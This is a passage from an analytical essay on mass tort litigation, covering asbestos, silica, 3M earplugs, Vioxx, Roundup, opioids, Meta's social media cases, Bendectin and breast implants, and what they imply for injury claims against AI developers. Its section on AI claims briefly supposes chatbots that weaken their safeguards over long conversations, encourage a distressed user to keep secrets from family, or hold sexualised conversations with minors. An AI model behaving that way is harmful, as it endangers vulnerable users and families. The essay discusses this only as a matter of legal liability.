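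McGovern had watched this happen in Triana, Alabama, where about 1,200 residents sued the Olin Corporation in 1979 over pollution from the pesticide DDT. Olin thought it had a strong defence but distrusted juries, so in 1981 it agreed to pay each plaintiff $10,000 and provide a health facility and a cleanup. New plaintiffs sued within months, and by the end of 1983 there were nearly 10,000 of them. In 1986 Olin settled again, this time through a class action that also covered people who might fall ill later. It paid $15 million for a class that eventually had 13,000 members, or about $1,150 each.

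The Triana case fits the theory well, but McGovern chose his examples from cases he had worked on. Hensler (2021), in *Improving Our Understanding of Mass Claims Evolution, Management, and Resolution*, points out that nobody had systematically measured what share of injured people file claims in different mass torts, or whether consolidation raises that share. Between 2011 and 2020 the federal panel created MDLs from 4,765 lawsuits, and another 51,435 joined later, a nearly twelvefold increase. Some of that growth would probably have happened without consolidation, as more people learned what had injured them.

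Hensler suggests comparing these MDLs with litigation that the panel refused to consolidate. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the panel may turn down the waves that were least likely to grow. Some of the extra claims may also be valid, since most people with a valid injury claim never bring it, and cheaper filing can help them as well as people with no injury.

### Asbestos claimants without cancer

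In the early 1990s the main asbestos defendants each received 10,000 to 20,000 claims a year. RAND found that by 2000 they were receiving three to five times as many, and that nearly all the growth came from people without cancer. Their share of new claimants rose from about 80% in the 1980s to more than 90% by the late 1990s.

To check whether asbestos disease was growing faster than expected, RAND compared a 1982 forecast of mesothelioma cases with the cases doctors later recorded. The two were close, and RAND concluded that the surge in claims more likely came from a change in who filed them. The comparison covers only mesothelioma, so it cannot rule out an unexpected rise in milder conditions, but such a rise would not easily explain a jump of that size within a decade.

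Many of the new claimants felt well. Weinstein and Lifland estimated that between two-thirds and 90% had no loss of function. An X-ray might show thickening of the membrane around the lungs that the person would never have noticed. They still had a reason to sue, because the time limit could start with the X-ray and leave them with no claim if they developed cancer later. Some courts solved this problem with deferred dockets, which let people file on time and put their claims on hold, with no payment unless they became ill.

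The diagnoses were a bigger problem. Lawyers arranged mass screenings at which doctors read thousands of X-rays. In one published study, researchers re-examined 439 tyre workers who had sued after a 1986 screening and found changes consistent with asbestos exposure in only 16. Independent doctors working for the Manville trust found no disease, or a milder disease than alleged, in about 41% of the claims they audited. Weinstein and Lifland caution that the auditors sometimes disagreed with each other, because faint marks on an X-ray are hard to classify.

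Litigation over silica, a mineral dust that also scars the lungs, exposed the problems with mass screening most clearly. In *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation* (2005), Judge Janis Jack reported that about 40 people filed silicosis claims in Mississippi in 2000, about 76 in 2001 and about 10,642 in 2002. She calculated from death records that the state should have had about eight new cases a year. Health officials had noticed no outbreak, and she called the surge a "phantom epidemic".

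Jack had required each plaintiff to submit a sworn fact sheet early in the case. The sheets showed that twelve doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 people, and she let defence lawyers question those doctors under oath. She concluded that lawyers, doctors and screening companies had "manufactured" the diagnoses for money. Brickman (2011), a critic of mass screening, quoted that passage to Congress. Jack added that the X-ray readings in asbestos cases were just as unreliable. The silica litigation then collapsed (PropertyCasualty360, 2009).

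Defendants usually ask for plaintiffs' medical details during discovery, but RAND (2009) notes that plaintiffs never have to provide them if the case settles first. A company that settles early to save legal costs may therefore pay for claims that nobody has checked.

### The earplug docket

The judge in the earplug MDL, Casey Rodgers, faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Soon after the cases reached her, she set up an administrative docket where lawyers could register clients before filing full lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Case Management Order No. 59* describes the docket as being for "otherwise unfiled claims". At its peak the earplug litigation accounted for about 30% of all pending federal cases, according to a news report republished by AWKO Law, a plaintiffs' firm.

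3M complained that the docket had let in masses of unchecked claims and asked Judge Rodgers to make claimants pay filing fees. She replied that she had never waived the fees and that the docket was an organisational tool created partly for 3M's benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's *3M's Request for Combat Earplug Users to Pay Filing Fee Blasted* (2022). Both positions had merit because such a docket shows a company roughly how many claims it might have to settle, but also makes it easy for claimants to add their names and provide evidence later.

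Many claimants never supplied that evidence. Rodgers dismissed about 20,000 claims in one group because the veterans had not submitted the required proof, according to Law360's *More Than 20,000 Claims Axed In 3M Earplug MDL*. By March 2024, courts had dismissed more than 41,000 of the roughly 293,000 claims covered by the settlement, or 14%, based on figures in 3M's *Combat Arms Earplugs Settlement Moves to Final Resolution* (2024). A dismissal does not prove that a claim was false, since some veterans may have lost their records or interest.

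The injury was also hard to verify. Tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, has no objective test in most cases, and soldiers can get it from gunfire whichever earplugs they wear. Quartz cites 971,990 tinnitus claims with the veterans' agency in 2012, so the pool of possible claimants was very large. In McGovern's terms, the earplug litigation was about as elastic as the asbestos litigation.

### How the parties set a price

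Lawyers on both sides use bellwether trials to estimate what an ordinary claim is worth, then multiply by the number of claims. A simple version of the calculation is:

V = N × (w × A × r × s + d)

V is the most the company should be willing to pay. N is the number of claims likely to qualify, w is the share of trials that plaintiffs win, and A is the average award when they win. The fraction r is the part of an award likely to survive appeal. The fraction s adjusts for severity, since an ordinary claim is usually worth less than the ones lawyers choose for trial, and d is the defence cost the company avoids by settling a claim.

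Suppose the imaginary humidifier maker faces 20,000 claims. About 30% of the claimants cannot prove that they owned the machine or have the disease, which leaves 14,000. Plaintiffs won five of ten bellwether trials, with an average award of $800,000 when they won, so the expected award was $400,000. If 60% of that survives appeal, the figure falls to $240,000. If an ordinary claim is a quarter as serious as the ones tried, it falls to $60,000. Adding $10,000 in avoided defence costs gives $70,000 a claim, or $980 million for all 14,000.

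If carrying each claim to the end would also cost the plaintiffs $20,000, they should accept anything above $40,000 per claim, or $560 million in total. The two sides then bargain between $560 million and $980 million. The settlement amount depends on which side can wait longer and how badly the company's investors want the uncertainty to end.

The result is very sensitive to a few trials. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, five wins would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. That range alone puts the company's maximum anywhere between about $450 million and $1.5 billion, and bellwether cases are rarely a random sample.

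The earplug trials show how large the severity adjustment can be. Juries awarded about $265 million to 13 plaintiffs, and 3M won six trials. The average across all 19 plaintiffs was about $14 million. Multiplying that by the 249,000 people who registered for the settlement gives roughly $3.5 trillion, far more than 3M could have paid. 3M settled for $6.01 billion, or about $24,000 per registered claimant. Three of the trials had produced most of the money, largely through punitive damages, and most veterans had milder or less well-documented injuries.

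Even so, 3M paid less than outsiders expected. Fortune (2023) reported estimates of about $8 billion from Barclays and up to $9.5 billion from Bloomberg Intelligence. Both were in the right range, which suggests that analysts can estimate what a wave of claims will cost fairly well once there are many verdicts and a known number of claims, though neither is available at the start.

### Getting claimants to accept

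A company that pays billions to settle wants the litigation to end. But a mass settlement outside a class action binds only the people who sign it, and those with the strongest claims have the most reason to refuse a standard payment. If they stay out, the company pays full price for the weaker claims and still faces trials over the strongest ones.

Merck's Vioxx settlement became the model for dealing with this. Merck had promised to fight every case, and it won most of the trials that reached a verdict. In November 2007 it offered $4.85 billion to about 47,000 plaintiffs, an average of roughly $100,000 each before legal fees. A points system set individual payments according to the injury, how long the person had taken the drug and other risks such as smoking. Merck could withdraw unless at least 85% of the claimants in each main category joined. Participating lawyers had to recommend the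 deal to all their eligible clients and, as far as ethical rules allowed, stop representing anyone who refused. More than 99% of eligible claimants enrolled.

Critics objected that the last condition left clients with little choice, since few could find another lawyer for a single case against Merck. 3M's deal pressured claimants differently. It had a 98% threshold, according to Claims Journal's *3M Agrees to Pay $6 Billion in US Military Earplug Lawsuit Settlement* (2023), and people who opted out faced earlier deadlines for expert reports and other documents, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Again, more than 99% took part.

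Participation thresholds do not resolve the claims of people who have not yet fallen ill. Bayer, which had bought Roundup's maker Monsanto, set aside $1.25 billion for future claimants in the settlement it announced in June 2020. The plan would have put them in a class, paused their suits and asked a panel of scientists whether the weedkiller causes cancer. The federal judge, Vince Chhabria, doubted that a panel could take that question away from juries, and Bayer withdrew the plan. In May 2021 he rejected a $2 billion replacement. Its payments would have run for only about four years, though the cancer can take ten or more to appear, and healthy gardeners had little reason to study a legal notice about it.

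Asbestos companies met the same obstacle in the 1990s, when the Supreme Court rejected two class settlements that would have covered future victims, in *Amchem* (1997) and *Ortiz* (1999). RAND reports that filings surged after those decisions and that many of the main defendants went bankrupt. In 2025, Bayer still faced more than 60,000 Roundup claims and was asking the Supreme Court to rule that federal law preempted many of them. In February 2026 it tried again to cover future claimants, proposing a class settlement of up to $7.25 billion in a Missouri court.

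### Bankruptcy as a way to end a wave

Unlike a mass settlement, bankruptcy stops nearly all suits at once, brings every claim before one court and lets a majority bind those who disagree. Under a special rule for asbestos companies, a plan that also covers future victims needs the votes of 75% of current claimants and a court-appointed representative for people who are not yet ill. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts*, a law review article, describes the argument that even financially healthy companies should have access to these tools, because a final settlement is worth more to a company and some of that extra value could go to victims.

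A fixed fund also changes how plaintiffs' lawyers treat weak claims. McGovern (2006), in *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans*, compared ten trust plans written over about twenty years. The plaintiffs' lawyers who negotiated them had voluntarily tightened the rules on who qualified and limited payments to people without cancer. Each extra claim had meant an extra fee in court, but in a trust it reduced the money available for clients who were dying.

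Since 2019, though, three well-known attempts to use bankruptcy this way have run into trouble. Purdue filed that year, and the Sackler family, which owned it, eventually offered up to $6 billion if the plan also ended opioid claims against them, although they had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a court could not protect the family from the claims of people who had not agreed. The parties negotiated a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, under which only creditors who consent give up their claims against the family, and a judge approved it in November 2025. Because of the ruling, the family is paying more and getting less protection than it had sought.

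Johnson & Johnson tried three times to resolve its talc claims in bankruptcy. In 2021 it used a Texas law to split a subsidiary in two and put the talc liabilities into a new company, which then filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed that case in January 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund the new company, which was therefore not in financial distress. A second filing failed within months. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected a third plan, worth roughly $9 billion, after finding serious flaws in the claimants' vote. The attempts delayed many talc trials but did not end the litigation. 3M's earplug subsidiary also filed for bankruptcy, in 2022, with a $1 billion pledge from 3M. A court dismissed the case, according to Green Matters, and 3M later paid $6 billion.

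### Who gets the money

Much of what companies spend on a mass tort never reaches the injured. RAND estimates that claimants kept 42 cents of each dollar that businesses and insurers had spent on asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Defence costs took 31 cents, and plaintiffs' lawyers and related costs took 27. In total, these costs came to about $40 billion, while claimants kept about $30 billion. Asbestos litigation was unusually expensive because each claimant often sued dozens of companies, which then fought each other and their insurers over who should pay. In a wave of claims against a single company, a smaller share of the money should go to these costs.

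Several of the largest payments went to governments. The tobacco settlement with the states, the opioid settlement with Johnson & Johnson and the distributors, and the 2023 PFAS deals with public water suppliers were all larger than the Vioxx, Roundup or earplug settlements. Even in the Purdue bankruptcy, individual victims are due to receive only about $865 million, or 12% of the total.

One reason is that a government can sue for its own costs. A state that has paid to treat a million smokers can use statistics to show how much smoking added to its costs, without proving why any one of them fell ill. The state is also a single plaintiff with a very large claim, so its lawyers don't need to advertise for clients.

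Penalties are another reason. In a suit over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, California's attorney general accused Johnson & Johnson of misleading doctors and patients about the risks. The state did not have to prove that the mesh had injured anyone. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations of the state's consumer-protection laws and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, for a total of about $344 million. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

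### What this means for AI claims

An AI developer often serves the same model to millions of people, so many of their claims would share important questions, such as what the company's tests showed before release, whether it knew that long conversations could weaken the model's safeguards, and whether it could have added a cheap feature to stop a conversation about suicide. The answers would come from one set of documents and witnesses. As in earlier waves, the first successful plaintiffs would pay for evidence that other plaintiffs could use.

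But two people who tell a chatbot about the same problem may get very different replies, whereas every pair of 3M's earplugs had the same design. The chatbot may give one person the number of a crisis line and encourage the other to keep a secret from their family. Developers also update their models often, so two plaintiffs may have used different versions under the same name.

These differences are a serious obstacle to class actions but matter much less for an MDL, because the statute requires only one or more common questions of fact. Personal-injury claims against AI developers are therefore likely to gather as separate suits before one judge. *MDL Drano* (Gilles and Friedman, 2021) argues that judges could also certify a class for a single shared issue, such as whether a safeguard was defective, and leave each person's injury for later. Lawyers have long assumed that class actions are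 unavailable in mass torts, so developers cannot count on this approach, but it remains possible.

Personalised output would also make claims harder to value. A verdict about one teenager's conversations may be a poor guide to what a jury would award over another's, which widens the range of plausible settlements. Developers may settle the worst cases privately before trial, as some social media companies have done, which would leave even less information for valuing the rest. A points system like Merck's could eventually sort claims by length of use, content of the replies and severity of injury.

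Chat logs would help with that sorting. They are far better evidence than a faint X-ray or a veteran's memory of which earplugs he wore, and a judge could require them with an early fact sheet. A plaintiff whose logs contain nothing harmful would then drop out quickly. Logs would also help plaintiffs with strong claims. If the developer had to search its records for similar conversations, the search might show how common the problem was.

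How much the number of AI claims can grow will depend mostly on which injuries courts accept. Claims over suicides and killings linked to chatbots are limited in number, because each needs a death and a record of what the chatbot wrote. Claims of emotional dependence, anxiety or lost sleep could come from a much larger share of users, and doctors would have to rely heavily on what patients told them. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for emotional harm without physical injury. If they stay reluctant, AI injury litigation may look more like air-crash litigation, with a limited number of claims from separate events, than like asbestos litigation. If they accept a diagnosis that many heavy users could meet, advertising could produce a surge of claims within a year or two.

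Contracts could keep some claims out of court. Many online services require users to accept arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears each dispute, and to give up class actions. OpenAI's terms for American users have included both conditions. The Supreme Court has enforced such terms since 2011, even for claims too small to pursue alone. They are harder to enforce for the most serious AI injuries. Minors can often cancel their contracts, courts disagree about whether a dead user's agreement binds the family, and a stranger attacked by a user has not agreed to the terms.

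Arbitration can also become expensive for the company, which usually has to pay a fee for each case, and lawyers have learned to file thousands at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before anyone had decided a claim. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause the following year after customers filed about 75,000 demands. McGovern's superhighway effect, in which easier filing draws more claims, can occur in a private system too, although most arbitration is confidential and produces no public verdict to attract other claimants.

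Arbitration clauses and personalised output offer developers little protection against a state, because an attorney general has not accepted the terms of service and does not need to certify a class. If a developer told every user that its chatbot was safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, the state could base its case on that one statement and seek a penalty for each user who saw it. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, penalties for a million users could reach $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to set a lower figure.

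## The social media cases, 2022 to 2026

Families, school districts and states accuse Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap of designing apps that teenagers find hard to stop using. This wave is the closest of the past waves to AI. It began about ten months before ChatGPT was released, and Google and Meta develop AI models as well as social media. The plaintiffs also had to get past Section 230, the federal liability shield that AI developers may try to use.

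### Leaked research and the first suits

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta (then called Facebook), had copied. The articles reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' case back to these articles. Some of this evidence was therefore public before the first suit, whereas lawyers in the Dalkon Shield and PFAS waves had to sue to get comparable evidence from company files.

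Families started suing in early 2022. The California state cases became a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5255, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. The federal cases became an MDL, number 3047, under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. By November 2026 each held more than 3,000 cases, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

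State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Meta in 2021. In October 2023 a bipartisan group of 33 sued the company in federal court, as Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023) reported, and nine others sued in their own states. They alleged that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its apps and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent.

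### Design instead of content

If a family sued because Instagram had shown their daughter posts about extreme dieting, Section 230 would probably defeat the claim, because other users wrote those posts. The actual plaintiffs therefore sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so the user never reaches the end of the page. They argued that these features cause compulsive use whatever the posts contain.

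On October 13, 2023, Judge Kuhl ruled on the companies' request to throw the claims out at the start. She dismissed several types of claim, including the product liability claims, but allowed the negligence claim against all the defendants and a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta to proceed, as she recounts in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024). The plaintiffs in her court would therefore have to prove that the companies had been careless.

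A month later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers took a different view in federal court and let some design-defect claims go ahead along with negligence, according to pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, an anonymous online chronology of the litigation. The litigation moved forward in both courts even though the two judges disagreed about product liability on much the same allegations. Failing to establish that a chatbot is a product may therefore be less of a setback for AI plaintiffs than it appears.

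In her 2024 order, Kuhl held that the plaintiffs could not base a negligence claim on a company's failure to remove child sexual abuse material, because deciding what to take down is a publisher's job. She reached this conclusion even though she found the allegations "exceptionally concerning". But Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because someone else's content was necessary to the injury. She cited an earlier case in which predators had used a website to find rape victims. The site hosted the victim's profile, yet it could still be liable for failing to warn her about a danger it knew of.

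The theory faced a harder test in November 2025, when Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked Kuhl to end the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. before trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led her to content. Kuhl answered in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025) that a feature can itself cause harm by drawing someone into compulsive viewing, and that K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her. Kuhl rejected a free-speech defence for similar reasons and sent the case to a jury.

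AI plaintiffs may need this argument less. Kuhl also noted in the 2024 order that an online service can be liable for its own speech, subject to the First Amendment. A chatbot's replies come from the developer's model, so the developer has a harder time attributing them to another user.

### The first verdicts

K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the verdict, said more than a decade of using Instagram, YouTube and similar sites had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distorted view of her own appearance. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million to come from Meta and $1.8 million from Google.

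The companies mainly disputed causation. They argued that if anything had harmed K.G.M., it was the content, and Meta pointed out that she used Instagram and not Facebook because she preferred what she saw there. Kuhl had agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex". But California law required only that the design be a substantial factor in the harm, and Kuhl allowed an expert to testify that features such as autoplay can contribute to it. K.G.M. also claimed that the companies should have warned users. Her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the risks.

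Meta is appealing. If a higher court rules that Section 230 or the First Amendment bars the design theory, it could weaken thousands of similar claims, much as the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned the first opioid judgment after other companies had already agreed to pay.

The amounts in New Mexico were much larger. The state sued Meta for endangering children and violating state consumer-protection law, and won what Fortune (2026) calls the first jury verdict against the company over child safety. Meta owes roughly $375 million in civil penalties. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state, most of it for treatment services, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also ordered changes to the apps. Meta is challenging these judgments too.

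Together the two sums come to $942 million, or roughly $450 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In the summer of 2026, Meta faced two more trials brought by states. Tennessee's attorney general told a jury on July 27 that Meta had hidden harms its own researchers had found, according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. A multistate federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties in that case could reach $1.4 trillion, close to the company's market value. Legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible.

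Jurors in Oakland heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, but not from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whom lawyers had planned to call. On August 26 Meta settled with nearly every state, including Tennessee, whose trial was almost over. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, although some articles later that week still described approval as pending. The deal came two years and ten months after the states sued, compared with four and a half years for tobacco and seven for opioids.

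News reports give different totals for the money and the number of states, mostly because the totals cover different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4 states | The first group to go to trial in Oakland |
| 29 states | The plaintiffs in the federal suit by the time of trial |
| 33 attorneys general | The group that announced the federal suit in 2023 |
| 51 attorneys general, up to $17.1 billion | The multistate deal: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
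| 52 attorneys general, about $18 billion | The multistate deal plus a separate one with Texas |
| $12.19 billion | The firm part of the multistate deal |
| $12.7 billion | The firm part with Texas included |

Florida and New Mexico are the only states outside both deals. The division between firm and conditional money comes from Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) and the company's announcement (Meta, 2026). Rossini's *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) describes $12.7 billion as about 70% of $17 billion, but it is 70% of the $18 billion total that includes Texas.

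Meta will pay the remaining $5 billion or so only if its rivals accept similar design restrictions and make payments of their own. Meta's announcement names YouTube and TikTok, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the agreement itself also covers Snap. A rival can meet the design condition through a settlement, a new law or verified voluntary compliance. The conditional payment gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

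In September TikTok settled with Alabama for at least $100 million, or about $19 per resident. Meta's firm payments average about $42 per person across the 51 jurisdictions in the multistate deal. At Alabama's rate, TikTok would owe those jurisdictions roughly $5.5 billion, close to the $5.3 billion that Meta wants it to match. The minimum from one state's settlement is weak evidence of what TikTok would pay nationally, but it suggests that $5.3 billion is plausible.

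### What the settlement costs Meta

The firm $12.19 billion works out at about $1.2 billion a year for ten years. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so each payment is about 0.6% of one year's revenue. Money due later is also worth less today. If Meta pays in ten equal annual instalments, starting a year from now, and the discount rate is 8%, the present value is:

$1.219 billion × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $8.2 billion

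That is about 15 days of 2025 revenue. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the charge covers only the firm payments, including Texas, it implies a discount rate of about 4.6%, so the two estimates are consistent.

Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, a critical statement by an advocacy group, equates the full $17 billion to roughly ten days of profit a year. The firm part alone is closer to seven days. Meta's shares were up about 2.2% on the morning of the announcement, a gain of roughly $30 billion for a company worth around $1.4 trillion. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors had evidently feared something worse than $18 billion.

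The design changes could cost more than the cash. Teenagers in the participating states will get:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- muted notifications during school hours, and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use;
- hidden counts of likes, and no cosmetic-surgery or extreme makeup filters;
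- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised, and of turning autoplay off.

Meta must also get better at telling children, teenagers and adults apart, and must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

When people spend less time on Meta's apps, it has fewer ads to sell, but its costs hardly fall. If the restrictions reduced worldwide revenue by more than 0.6%, they would cost Meta more each year than the firm payments. Teenagers in these states are a small part of its audience, but many will be adult users within a few years, and those who get used to another app may not come back. Meta has insisted that its rivals accept the same limits, which suggests that it takes this risk seriously.

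The effect could also be small. A two-hour daily limit doesn't affect many teenagers' use, parents can lift the limit, and direct messages are exempt. Meta has promised to keep the time limit and the night block for only five years. If its rivals join, the commitment extends to ten years, the night block lengthens to nine hours and the time limit becomes one hour per app.

An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, with access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding.

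### The trials that did not happen

K.G.M.'s case is still the only individual claim in the litigation to reach a verdict. The first federal test case, brought by a Kentucky school district, ended in May 2026 when Meta settled, the last of the four companies to do so. The defendants had chosen that case, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. The next individual trial in Los Angeles was due in July, but TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff, who then dropped the claim against Meta.

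In October the court began choosing a jury to hear the claims of two teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube had settled with them weeks earlier. Meta settled just before opening statements, and Snap settled on November 2. The terms are confidential.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature caused a particular person's illness. But that is a subtle argument for an unpopular defendant, so the companies are settling "even cases they might win". Settling is sensible because other claims are pending. If a second loss raised the average price of 3,000 claims by only $10,000, it would cost the defendants $30 million, so it can be worth paying one plaintiff far more than her own case justifies.

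A settlement also keeps evidence out of open court. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner, thinks Snap settled mainly because a trial would have exposed thousands of internal documents. This is a critic's guess, but the timing is consistent with it. Rossini makes a similar point about Oakland, where some of the evidence about Meta's research on young users, and about how its lawyers handled the findings, will now stay hidden.

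The loss of information about prices is easier to measure. One win in one trial is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. In the earplug wave, ordinary claims settled for a tiny fraction of the average verdict, so multiplying K.G.M.'s $6 million by 3,000 claims to get $18 billion could greatly overstate the total. The abandoned trials would have shown how juries treat plaintiffs with different histories and how they judge Snapchat's design. The settlement amounts are secret, so outsiders cannot use them instead.

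Meta's deal with the states does not cover claims by individuals or by about 1,300 school districts. The next school-district trial, for Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

### Settlement and accountability

Rossini told Bansal that people should not confuse a wave of settlements with accountability or regulatory reform. The companies have admitted nothing, and a settlement sets no precedent for other plaintiffs. Several critics also find Meta's deal too weak. Jennifer King, a policy researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place, although K.G.M. had named it among the features that harmed her. Meetali Jain, who runs an organisation that sues technology companies, objected that the deal relies too much on parents to police their children. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argues that Meta probably got what it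 wanted, since it avoided a drastic redesign and may gain an advantage over its rivals.

These objections are fair, but the deal still does more than Meta's earlier promises did. The company introduced teen accounts in 2024 and could have weakened them at any time. The new limits apply by default, and a court can enforce them. James Steyer, who founded the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, took the settlement as proof "that the prospect of paying real money works".

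It is harder to establish whether teenagers will be better off. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified in Oakland, wants independent measurement of the harm young people experience, because a company can install every required feature without reducing that harm. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see them. A new research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it, but those users may differ from the ones most at risk.

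New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the multistate deal was weaker than what his state had already won in court. The protections he named included a direct ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between AI chatbots and minors.

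## Waves that failed or were stopped by law

Most of the waves described so far ended in large payments. In others the plaintiffs got little or nothing because the science went against them, judges rejected their legal theory, or a legislature protected the industry.

### Bendectin and mobile phones

Bendectin was a morning-sickness pill that roughly 30 million women took between 1956 and 1983. The first suit blaming it for a birth defect came in 1977, and about 2,000 claims followed. The maker, Merrell, stopped selling the drug in 1983 and offered $120 million the next year to end the litigation, but an appeals court rejected the class on which the deal depended. Merrell therefore went to trial, and in 1985 a single jury ruled for the company on causation in more than 800 suits.

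The best-known Bendectin plaintiffs were Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys born with limb defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of other researchers' data. More than 30 published studies, covering some 130,000 patients, had found no link between the drug and birth defects. The trial judge rejected the experts' testimony because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader one. A federal judge now asks whether the expert's theory is testable, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method gives wrong answers and how widely scientists accept it.

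The boys lost anyway. In 1995 the appeals court excluded their experts under the new test, and it also set a numerical bar. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, the probability that the drug caused one exposed child's defect is:

P = (R − 1) ÷ R

R is the relative risk, the rate of the defect among exposed children divided by the rate among unexposed children. Suppose 10 babies in 10,000 have the defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 have it with the drug. R is then 1.5 and P is one third, so all 15 families would lose, even though the drug caused five of the defects. P exceeds one half only when R exceeds 2.

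A family relying only on statistics about chatbots and suicide would face the same problem. If 14 in 100,000 comparable non-users die by suicide each year, the rate among users would have to exceed 28 in 100,000. A chat log can solve this problem by providing evidence about the individual case, but the Bendectin families had no similar record.

Some juries found for Bendectin plaintiffs, once for $95 million, but judges eventually overturned those verdicts. The litigation lasted about two decades. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again.

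Mobile phone litigation failed because courts did not accept the plaintiffs' scientific evidence. In 1992 David Reynard sued a phone maker over his wife's fatal brain tumour, and shares in phone companies fell after he described the case on television the following January. A federal judge ended the suit in 1995 for lack of sound scientific evidence. In 2002 another judge excluded the experts in an $800 million suit by a Maryland neurologist. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified phone radiation as possibly carcinogenic, one category below the "probably carcinogenic" rating it later gave Roundup's main ingredient. But brain cancer rates had barely changed as phones spread to nearly everyone. Phone makers had as many potential claimants as any defendant in history, but lawyers had little to gain from those numbers without an expert they could put before a jury.

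### Breast implants

The makers of silicone breast implants paid before results from the main studies were available. Women began suing in 1977 over ruptured implants. In 1984 a San Francisco jury accepted the broader claim that leaking silicone had damaged a woman's immune system, and awarded about $1.7 million. In December 1991 another jury awarded $7.3 million, and a month later the FDA asked manufacturers to stop selling the implants.

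Claims then surged. In April 1994 the main manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion global settlement, and more than 400,000 women registered for it, far more than the fund could pay at the promised rates. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. Its eventual plan provided up to $3.2 billion.

Two months after the 1994 deal, Mayo Clinic researchers published a study that found no association between implants and connective-tissue disease. A panel of scientists appointed by the MDL judge reached a similar conclusion in 1998, as did the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, in 1999. The institute did find that ruptures and painful hardening around the implant were common, so many of the women had real injuries. But the evidence did not support the expensive claims, which were about diseases such as lupus.

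The companies had done little research on long-term safety, and jurors who saw internal documents about leaks were unwilling to give them the benefit of the doubt. AI developers could be in the same position if claims of psychological harm accumulate faster than researchers can study them. A large settlement would then be poor evidence that chatbots had caused the harm.

### Fast food and video games

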